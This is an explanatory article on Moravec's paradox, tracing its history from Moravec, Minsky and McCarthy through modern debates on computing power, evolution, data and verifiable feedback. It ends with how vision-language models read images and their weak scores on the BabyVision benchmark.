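# Moravec's paradox and why AI systems can be unreliable on tasks that are easy for humans

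## What Moravec observed and what the words mean

Moravec's paradox is the observation that human reasoning tasks are often easy for machines, while human perception, movement and common sense are hard for them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers" out of computers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This seems paradoxical because people learn to see and walk years before they learn checkers, so one might expect a machine that plays checkers like an adult to already see and move at least as well as a one-year-old.

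By 1988 computers had been playing board games for three decades. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec recounted that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM machine in 1958 and adjusted how it scored positions, beat the Connecticut champion Robert Nealey. Chess took longer, but a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs in 1977, as Moravec noted in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he wrote in 1976 and later updated. In the same essay he credited Mathlab, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with doing algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields.

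Robots of the period were very slow, and most worked only in simple surroundings. Moravec (1984), in *Mobile Robots*, described two early ones. Shakey, which Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, needed a room with clean walls and a few large smooth objects, and even there its vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp. The Stanford Cart could cross an ordinary cluttered room, but only a metre at a time, and before each move a mainframe computer worked on the camera images for about 15 minutes. Crossing a large room took about twenty moves and five hours, which was as long as the batteries lasted. A successor, Neptune, had cut the crossing time to under an hour by 1984. The robots small companies were selling in 1988 followed prearranged paths by sensing walls and special markers. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) conceded that these machines had not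 attracted customers and that the companies had failed.

Chess illustrates both halves of the claim. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, reported that two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon played at grandmaster level, among the top 100 players in the world, when somebody typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable. Moravec wrote that reasoning programs worked from "small amounts of clear and correct information prepared by human beings". In chess, the person typing the moves had already done the seeing.

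Other researchers had come to similar views. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, and his colleague Seymour Papert spent several years on a robot that could build with children's blocks. Minsky described the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. The robot needed programs to find the edges of blocks in a camera image, recognise its own hand, check by touch what the camera had suggested, and confirm that each planned step had happened. Even the rule against taking blocks from the tower to build the tower turned out to be a problem. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In *Uncommon Sense*, another section of the book, he compared a child's block-building with a 1956 program for mathematical logic and a 1961 program for college calculus. Each program contained no more than a hundred or so facts, most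 of them similar, whereas a child playing with blocks draws on knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, support and balance.

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized three and a half decades of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks criticized early AI researchers, writing in 2002 that they took intelligence to be "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room, since children of four or five do both without effort.

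These four remarks are not independent evidence. Moravec, Minsky and Brooks all built robots and drew on the experience of a small field, and Pinker was summing up that field from outside. Brooks's remark explains why researchers were surprised, and it would do so equally well whatever made vision and walking hard to program.

### Three claims with one name

People who cite Moravec's paradox may mean a historical report, a causal explanation or a forecasting rule, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

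Up to the 1980s, programs matched capable adults at several formal tasks, while robots fell far behind small children at seeing and moving. The historical record supports this well, but the programs were narrow. A chess computer of 1988 could not do calculus, and neither it nor Mathlab could have held a conversation.

The evolutionary explanation is that natural selection has shaped sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought only recently, so the older skills are more intricate than they feel. One can accept Moravec's observation without accepting this explanation. Moravec had a second explanation, that the computers of the time were far too slow for vision.

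The forecasting rule is that the tasks people find easiest will be the last ones machines take over. Moravec applied it in his 1998 article, where he pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as rising water. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected to be submerged within another half century. Pinker likewise thought that stock analysts and petrochemical engineers should worry about their jobs, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades.

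Moravec's dated predictions fit the rule less well than his flood metaphor does. *The Universal Robot* predicts general-purpose robots that clean bathrooms and cook meals around 2000 to 2010, and robots that can also reason about their surroundings only in the 2030s. A good deal of perception and movement would therefore come before the full use of reasoning. Moravec thought that raw data from cameras and other sensors was too plentiful and noisy for reasoning programs. He thought they would first need a robot with a good software simulation of its surroundings, which would hold the same information in orderly form.

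Erdil (2024) states a weaker version of the rule in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, writing that a task's difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software that marks out every cat in a photograph did not match people until the 2010s. Under the strong version, the two kinds of difficulty run in opposite directions, so we should expect machines to have trouble with tasks people find easy. If the two are unrelated, how easy people find a task doesn't help a forecaster predict how well a machine will do it.

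Researchers disagree about whether Moravec's paradox describes a general law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks it doesn't. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he objects that nobody has ever tested the rule and that the pattern reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. He also calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious". He mostly doesn't dispute Moravec's historical observations, and he grants that choosing the moves is the easy part for a chess-playing robot.

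The 1988 sentence mentions perception and mobility, but people now apply the term just as readily to everyday common sense, including questions that involve no camera or robot. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Moravec was probably making a point about how much computation each kind of skill requires, and that current usage has moved away from it.

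Still, Moravec's essay of the 1970s already grouped "seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning" as the most disappointing areas. His 1991 essay describes a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Minsky made a similar complaint in *Logical vs. Analogical*, writing that the most advanced systems could compete with human specialists but could not do many things that seem easy to children. In those years, a lack of common sense largely meant a lack of facts. The Cyc project set out to write those facts down, and its staff estimated that they would need over one hundred million logical sentences. Today's systems can describe bicycles and diseases at length, so missing facts are a less likely explanation when one of them gives a senseless answer.

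### How a language model is made

Most of the systems in the current debate are language models, which are AI systems that first learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The core of each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training starts with a very large collection of text from web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program shifts all the network's weights slightly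 in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns things like grammar and facts about bicycles to the extent that they help it predict text, without any programmer entering them.

At this point the model continues text, which is different from answering a question well. On a web page, for example, a question is often followed by another question. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and the training program changes the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Sometimes the grader is a person, or a second model trained to imitate people's preferences. In mathematics and programming it can be an automatic check, such as whether the final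 number matches, the program passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof. These signals are called verifiable feedback. Many recent models write out long intermediate work before they answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of work that tend to lead to high scores.

The trained model produces its answer one token at a time, normally choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, so a screenshot of one mistake is weak evidence of how often the model makes it.

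A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. In a common design, software divides the picture into small patches, another network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the language model processes these lists together with the tokens of the question. The output is usually text.

In 2026 models of this general kind proved famous conjectures that had long been open. Language models have also failed questions a child can answer. For example, some advised walking to a nearby car wash, which would leave the car at home. Both tasks reach the model as text, so this contrast doesn't involve the cameras and arms that made Moravec's robots so slow. The contrast is also looser than it sounds, because the proof and the blunder may come from different products, or from versions released months apart. The proof may also be the best result of a long and expensive effort, and the blunder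 a quick reply.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

Researchers use benchmarks to get beyond such anecdotes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other and with people. The human baseline is the score that a specified group of people reached on the same test.

A model's score means little without a human baseline. Suppose a model gets 70% on a set of picture puzzles. If ordinary adults get 98%, the model has a serious weakness at something people find easy, but if they get 65%, the puzzles are hard for people too. The group tested has to be stated because specialists with an hour per question and online workers with thirty seconds will produce different baselines from the same test. Unclear instructions may also lower either group's score. A benchmark can also overstate a model's ability if the questions and answers were on the web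 before training, because the model may have learned them.

By this standard, the two halves of the 1988 claim were not equally well supported. Chess programs played humans in tournaments under the same rules, which provided a very good human baseline. The comparison with a one-year-old was a figure of speech, since robots and infants had no common test. This hardly mattered in 1988, when a robot could take hours to cross a room and was clearly worse at it than a person. A careful baseline matters more when a model and a group of people score ten percentage points apart, because which one is ahead can depend on which people took the test.

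## Why reasoning might be easier to build than perception

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why computers of the 1980s could do algebra while robots could hardly cross a room. Vision may need far more computing power than algebra does. Natural selection may have made human sight and movement so good that engineers have trouble matching them. Machines may lack records of the things people do without putting them into words. And computers can check a proof or a chess game automatically, but not most everyday judgements. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about which tasks machines will master next, and some fit 1988 much better than 2026.

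### Computing power

Moravec first attributed the difficulty of perception to slow hardware, and only later to evolution. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

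In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976), Moravec tried to calculate how far the PDP-10 fell short of human vision. He started from the retina, where researchers had worked out what some of the layers of neurons do. Each layer applies a simple operation to the whole image, such as picking out edges or motion. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, so he treated the image as a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as one such layer, so he assumed that it performs a thousand simple operations on every image. The eye handles about ten images a second. By this estimate, human vision performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations per second, each on a million-pixel image.

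To estimate the computer's speed, Moravec took a typical operation, subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel. A carefully hand-written program needed at least 10 seconds to do this to a 256 by 256 pixel picture. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds. The PDP-10 could therefore do 1/160 of an operation per second while the visual system did 10,000, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million. Moravec then allowed for a computer's ability to skip operations that part of a picture doesn't need. He described this as a discount of one order of magnitude, but rounded generously to reach an estimate of 100,000 PDP-10s.

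The thousand operations per image is the least certain number here, because Moravec had evidence about the retina but assumed that the cortex behind it works in the same way and as intensively.

McCarthy answered within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he accepted the figures for the sake of argument and argued that a slow computer should still finish eventually. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture completely in just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine, the KL-10, would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, someone could run the brute-force program overnight and demonstrate human-level vision on a single photograph. McCarthy called it "simply false"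 that anyone knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. He also doubted that a billion times more computing power would be enough with the ideas then available, although he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

This is a good reply to the claim that researchers had a working vision program and only needed a faster machine. It is less effective against Moravec's broader argument that fast computers let people try many clumsy schemes and improve the ones that work. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Suppose nobody knows which operations to apply, and a program has to learn them from a million photographs. At 160,000 seconds per photograph, one pass through the collection would take about 5,000 years.

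Vision did eventually improve in roughly this way. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved the recognition of objects in photographs. AI as Normal Technology notes that researchers had established most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s. It attributes the delay to the fact that AI researchers had only recently begun to use graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. So a lack of computing power had been holding vision back. But the successful networks learned their own operations from examples, and McCarthy was right that in 1976 nobody had a program that would have worked on a faster computer.

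Moravec's paradox requires not only that vision be hard, but also that reasoning need little computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of a retina and 100 million MIPS to do the work of a whole brain. He estimated that a person doing general calculations step by step works at less than a millionth of a MIPS. Between 1960 and 1990 most AI programs ran at around 1 MIPS, because research budgets per machine fell about as fast as computer prices. Such a machine calculates over a million times faster than a person but is a thousand times too slow to replace a retina. By 1997 researchers had more than 100 MIPS, and computers were starting to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

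The claim that reasoning needs little computing holds for arithmetic and algebra much better than for top-level chess. Moravec rated the special chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS, about 3,000 times his estimate for a retina. Chess was ahead of vision partly because its prestige had attracted large computer companies and specialist chip designers.

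Moravec's estimate of the whole brain's computing power also rose, from a trillion operations per second in 1974 to ten trillion in *Mind Children* and a hundred trillion in his 1998 book, where he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. When computing power doubles every year or two, a tenfold error in the estimate shifts a forecast by only three to seven years.

A bigger problem for the hardware explanation is that sufficiently fast hardware now exists. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, which he considers similar to a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. AI companies own enormous numbers of these chips, yet robots are still clumsy with their hands. Slow computers convincingly explain the Stanford Cart's limitations, but they can't be the main reason machines do badly at some tasks now.

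### Evolution

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Abstract thought, by contrast, was "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and "not all that intrinsically difficult". His argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only very recently.
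2. The longer selection has worked on a skill, the closer the brain's method is to the best possible one.
3. Engineers find it harder to match a nearly ideal method than a poor one.
4. People do highly refined skills without conscious effort, and so think of them as easy.

If all of this is true, the skills that feel easiest will tend to be the hardest to build.

The age of a skill is doubtful evidence of its quality. McCarthy had already remarked in 1976 that most of evolution's two billion years seemed to have gone into very simple life, perhaps cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. Erdil gives a more direct counterexample. Basic communication between animals is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds the condition that an old skill must also have mattered a lot for survival and reproduction. An animal gains little from communicating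 well if its companions communicate badly, so selection for the skill was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

This repairs the argument but makes it harder to apply. It's fairly easy to estimate how old a skill is, but much harder to estimate how strongly selection favoured it. Forecasters who infer strong selection from machines' poor performance at a skill are using circular reasoning.

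Engineers have also overtaken a very old skill before. Moravec's 1976 essay compared AI with flight, where people went far beyond birds within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. At the time, he used evolution to argue for optimism. Octopuses, birds and mammals had developed intelligent behaviour largely independently, so he thought it need not be so hard to build.

Erdil's version of the evolutionary argument, from December 2024, starts with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so storing the strength of each connection in one byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil gives the size of the human genome as about 3 billion base pairs, or 400 megabytes. Uncompressed, it would take 750 megabytes, because each base pair is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits. The correction doesn't weaken his argument, because the list of connection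 strengths would still be more than 100,000 times larger than the genome.

Genes can't store the brain's connections one by one, so Erdil concludes that they specify its general architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and that the rest is learned during a person's life. He estimates that this learning takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations, based on 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second over thirty years, or about a billion seconds. By his account, leading AI systems already match or exceed this, and they see far more data than any person. He reasons that if people are still better at something, the brain must be using better algorithms for it. He expects the best of these algorithms to be in sight, hearing and movement, where natural selection was strong and lasted a long time.

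The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a related argument in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), but put more emphasis on what animals can do at birth. A colt walks within hours, and young spiders can hunt without lessons. Zador thinks that the genome is too small to list every neural connection, but that a short set of wiring rules can generate a very large and useful structure. If so, a robot whose network starts from random weights has to learn things that are built into a newborn colt. Erdil's 10^23 to 10^25 operations would then leave out the work that evolution had already done on the human brain.

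Erdil also suggests that people misjudge difficulty because they tend to call a task hard when the best people are much better at it than the typical person. Natural selection reduces such differences in skills that matter for survival, so nearly everyone walks competently, whereas one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. As a forecasting rule, he suggests that the bigger the gap between the best and the typical person after equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task.

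One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that most people couldn't match the physical skill of Olympic gymnasts or professional basketball players however much they trained. Another replied that these sports are not the old activities Erdil had in mind, and that people differ only modestly in walking and running, since the best marathon runners take about 2 hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about 9. The first reader also thought that walking feels easy because nobody remembers the years it took to learn. This is a serious rival explanation. Practically everyone gets thousands of hours of walking practice, so it's hard to tell whether genes or practice make people so alike at it.

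Narayanan challenges a different part of the argument, the assumption that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. Moravec himself wrote that reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. Narayanan suggests that a machine may therefore be unable to learn reasoning without that knowledge. His example is STRIPS, a planning program that Moravec praised. It could work out how to stack blocks in a certain order, but programs of this kind quickly failed on real-world problems, where nobody had specified all the rules in advance.

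This seems right as a criticism of the early programs, since people had to prepare their information for them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with it, because systems with no body and no childhood proved theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove. Narayanan could reply that these models learned from human writing, which already contains much of what people learn through their senses and experience. But then a machine can get the support it needs from text, and reasoning doesn't depend on first building a robot that can see and walk.

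### Data and tacit knowledge

A language model learns from text people have written, and a lot of human skill is never written down. A recipe calls for two eggs without explaining how hard to hold them. The Atlantic's *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* (2023) notes that people produce immense amounts of text in everyday life, while hardly anyone records the movements of their muscles and joints. Facts that everyone takes for granted are also scarce in text, because writers leave out what their readers already know.

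The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example that we recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Tacit knowledge was an obstacle when programmers had to write every rule by hand, because they could copy the rules of algebra from textbooks into Mathlab, but no textbook contained the rules for recognising a face.

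Machine learning removed part of that obstacle. A discussion with neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Persuasion gives the example of English adjective order. Native speakers put "little" before "blue" without thinking about it, and most couldn't state the rule. ChatGPT also gets the order right, because the pattern is in the text it learned from. Similarly, people can't explain how they recognise a cat, but they can label photographs of cats, and a network can learn from the labels. Building a skill into a machine therefore depends less than it did in 1988 on whether people can explain the skill, and more on whether using it leaves a record that a machine can learn from. Speaking and writing leave many such records, but there is almost no record of what people feel when an egg begins to slip from their grip.

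Hinton goes further and concludes from the adjectives that a learner needs no innate knowledge of language, only a lot of language to learn from. This is well supported for machines but much less clear for children, who learn to speak from far less language than a model reads. The whole data explanation has the same problem. A shortage of data may explain why today's methods fail at a task like handling objects, but not why a small child can learn it without more data. Erdil would answer that evolution gave the child better ways of learning.

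Models may misread pictures because the captions they learn from leave out visual details. Someone who posts a photograph of a birthday party, for example, will probably name the people in it but not say which cup is behind which plate. A shortage of images is not an obvious explanation, because the web is full of captioned photographs.

Robotics has lacked more than data. The Atlantic listed fewer researchers, less investment, companies that kept their findings to themselves, and experiments in which one mistake could break thousands of dollars' worth of equipment. Some of the data is missing because nobody had paid to collect it.

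### Feedback that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can do the scoring. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. An automatic checker can find the correct solution, and training can then strengthen whatever led to it. A person who spent ten minutes reading each attempt would need about four working weeks to check this one problem.

Chess, programming and mathematics allow automatic checks of an AI system's output. The rules of chess determine who has won, and proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. But as Narayanan points out, an AI system can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which of them were good.

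Narayanan connects this with the difference between closed and open-ended domains. A closed domain, such as chess, has a complete set of rules. In an open-ended domain, such as law or running a company, facts that nobody listed in advance can matter, and competent people may disagree about whether an answer was right. He mentions IBM's Watson as an example of a reasoning system that did very well in narrow demonstrations and then failed in real-world use.

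The results of 2026 fit this explanation well. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that AI was progressing faster in mathematics than in any other field. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November it released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous claim about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and Lean, a proof checker, verified it. These problems are much broader in scope than chess. A domain can evidently be closed, meaning that a computer can check the answer, and still include much of the hardest work people do.

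Even in mathematics, however, the checker covers only some of what matters. Michael Douglas, David Gross and the other experts who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof accepted it, but objected that it did not properly credit the human work it rested on. Lean cannot check for that, or for whether a new concept is a good one. Patel and Sanderson discuss conceptual breakthroughs whose value may take a century to become clear, which is too long for that value to be used as a training signal.

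Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One would expect such a gap if automatic checking drives progress. But open-ended work is also harder to measure. When people can't agree on how to score a business strategy, it's difficult to show that models have become better at writing one, even if they have.

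Verifiable feedback can't directly explain Moravec's original observation, because people wrote Mathlab by hand rather than training it on scored answers. But the old and new cases both involve closed domains. Complete rules allowed programmers in the 1960s to write a complete program, and they now allow a training program to check a model's answers.

Many physical tasks are also easy to check, such as whether a robot has picked up a can. But a real robot needs several seconds for each attempt and sometimes breaks something, whereas a model can write thousands of proofs at the same time. The explanation therefore works better if it includes how many checked attempts a developer can run, not just whether a check exists.

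### Where the explanations disagree

AI's success in mathematics and programming doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations based on evolution, data and feedback, because it fits all three. Both skills are recent in evolutionary terms, people have written a great deal of text in both, and computers can check the results of both. Tasks on which the explanations disagree are more informative.

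Management and fiction are two of these. In 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics, research, software engineering, novels, music and substantial parts of senior management early, all of which are new skills by evolutionary standards. He expected plumbing, car repair and surgery to take longer. His predictions about mathematics and software have held up well. But there is no automatic way to check whether a novel is good or a company is well run, so someone who thinks feedback is decisive would expect both to lag behind mathematics and software. The gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe slightly supports the feedback explanation. Slow progress in management doesn't refute Erdil, because he had already predicted severe shortages of data and legal and social obstacles there.

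Physical skills are a better test. The World (2026) reported in April that a robot arm had beaten champion table-tennis players with a skill it learned by trial and error. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes a robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human. A year earlier, the best robot had needed more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the same publication that picking up a Coke can is very difficult.

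Robots have had more success with racing and table tennis than with handling objects in a kitchen. Differences in feedback explain this better than the evolutionary age of the skills does. A race or a table-tennis match has a clear score and takes place on a standard track or table, which makes it close to a closed domain, while the objects in a kitchen vary far more. If older skills were harder to build, running would be harder than handling objects, since animals ran long before any of them had hands.

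These cases are not clear-cut evidence, though. A sprint tests motors as well as control, and cars have been faster than people for more than a century. Table tennis also passes Erdil's test for early automation, because champions are much better than the typical player. Hands may be difficult partly for mechanical reasons that none of the four explanations covers. In *사람 닮았다고 휴머노이드 아니다… 빠른 상용화, 낙관은 금물* (2026), Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, told Seoul Shinmun that dexterity depends on hardware as well as on something like a brain, and that his institute is designing new hardware for it.

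Companies are now, in effect, testing the data explanation. Raibert's institute has people steer robot hands through the same movement hundreds or thousands of times, and workers at the carmaker Rivian wear cameras that record their movements for robots to learn from, according to Big Technology's *Rivian CEO*. If robots with learning methods much like today's become dexterous soon after such recordings become plentiful, missing data was probably the main obstacle. If they remain clumsy after training on far more object handling than any person does in a lifetime, Erdil's claim that the brain has better algorithms for movement will look stronger.

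Moravec reassessed his predictions in a 2026 New York magazine profile by Dan Kagan-Kans. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), he thinks his forecast of human-level machines by about 2028 is more or less on track. He based that forecast on computing power, and he hasn't changed his mind about its importance. He admits he was wrong about the software. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, and he didn't take neural networks seriously, although Hinton was working on them down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) adds that he saw them as a kind of cargo cult, which copied the look of the brain without understanding it. He now spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT about spaceship designs and nuclear power. He has also owned several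 robot vacuum cleaners, and says his latest is the first that does what he expected of one in the 1980s.

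## How AI models read images, and where they fail

Vision-language models are good at naming what is in an ordinary photograph, which programs could not do in 1988. They have more trouble when the answer depends on exactly where something is, how a line continues or how many objects there are. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro vs Gemma 4 26B A4B*, a comparison by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (released in June 2025) scored 93.8% at identification but only 52.7% at counting. Roboflow also tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It scored 84.7% at transcribing text in images but only 46.5% at locating it.

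### From pixels to words

Suppose someone photographs a wall clock and asks a model for the time. Software first scales the photograph to a size the model accepts, say 896 by 896 pixels, and cuts it into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them. A patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, so it starts out as 588 numbers.

A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. It adds the patch's position in the picture, then repeatedly mixes the vectors, so the vector for a patch with the tip of a clock hand can also carry information about the rest of the hand. Developers often start with an encoder that has already learned to match pictures with their captions.

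A small network called the connector converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for its tokens. Many connectors also merge neighbouring patches to reduce computation. Merging them in groups of four would leave 1,024 vectors for the clock photograph. These vectors then go to the language model along with the question.

*BabyVLM* (2025) describes a miniature version of this design, with 23 million weights in the encoder and 7 million in the language model. In large systems, the encoder is a much smaller share of the model. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 401 million weights in its vision encoder, while the whole model uses 104 billion for each token, according to its Hugging Face page. But the language model's layers process the image vectors further, so they also help interpret the image.

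Information about position can be lost early, in the image encoder. If the clock nearly fills the picture and has a radius of 400 pixels, neighbouring minute marks are about 42 pixels apart, or three patches. If the clock is only a tenth as wide, the marks are 4 pixels apart and a single patch contains about three of them. The encoder then has to fit their exact positions into one vector along with everything else about the patch. Training on captions does little to teach it this, because captions leave out most such details.

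Following a line that winds across a picture is difficult because no single vector represents the whole line. The network has to link the line in one patch to its continuation in the next, dozens of times in a row, and it can switch to the wrong line at any crossing. Counting is difficult partly because the number of patches doesn't match the number of objects. A large object covers many patches, and one patch can contain several small objects.

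In the last step, the language model writes its answer in words. It can still use the image vectors as it writes, so it doesn't have to rely on its own description of the picture. But it must also use words for any intermediate result it writes down, such as how far it has followed a line.

### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision* (January 2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues tested models on visual tasks that need very little language. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standardized tests of visual development, and divided the skills into 22 types. For each type they picked four or five example images and searched the web for similar ones, which gave about 4,000 candidates. They discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a full solution for each remaining picture, and two experts had to agree on all three before the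 question was included. The final test has 388 questions.

Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered the whole set and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs. GPT-5.2 got 34.4%, Grok 4 got 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%, all at their highest reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the adults and the two best models for each type.

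| Family | Type of task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | 2D pattern completion | 100 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| | Count clusters | 88.9 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| | Count same patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 |
| | Find the different | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 |
| | Find the same | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| | Reconstruction | 100 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
| | Find the shadow | 100 | 54.4 | 21.7 |
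| | Pattern and colour completion | 87.5 | 50.0 | 32.5 |
| Tracking | Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| | Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| | Maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| | Metro map | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| | Recognize numbers and letters | 97.8 | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| Space | 3D cube unfold | 77.8 | 41.7 | 37.5 |
| | 3D pattern completion | 100 | 47.2 | 27.8 |
| | 3D views | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
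| | Count 3D blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| | Paper folding | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Patterns | Logic patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| | Mirroring patterns | 88.9 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| | Overlay patterns | 100 | 50.0 | 44.1 |
| | Rotation patterns | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 |

Each question type averages about 18 questions, so a single question changes a score by more than five points. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but large ones are more meaningful. Every adult correctly counted the blocks in the 3D stacks, including the hidden ones, while the better model was correct on about one stack in five. The models did comparatively well on logic and rotation patterns, where a rule such as "turn it by 90 degrees" is easy to write down.

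The comparison with children is weaker than the one with adults. It used only 20 of the 388 questions, because the test had to fit into one 45-minute class period. The children all came from the same school, with 20 in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12). Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. This doesn't show that three-year-olds can do all 22 question types. Some seem too hard for them, since even adults with degrees scored only 77.8% on unfolding cubes.

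Gemini 3 Pro had also scored 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. Some of that score may come from knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found models could get 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures.

Chen and colleagues think that the failures have a common cause, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. In their view, models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever language can't express faithfully. Words can convey "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of an edge. In one of their examples, Gemini had to find the puzzle piece that fits a gap. It described the pieces as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", and picked the wrong one. A person would compare the outlines directly. In another example, tangled lines led from three pieces of rubbish, including a cup, to coloured bins.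 Gemini described the cup's line as curving down, following the outside and going up to the green bin, but it had switched to another line at a crossing. The cup's line actually led to the blue bin.

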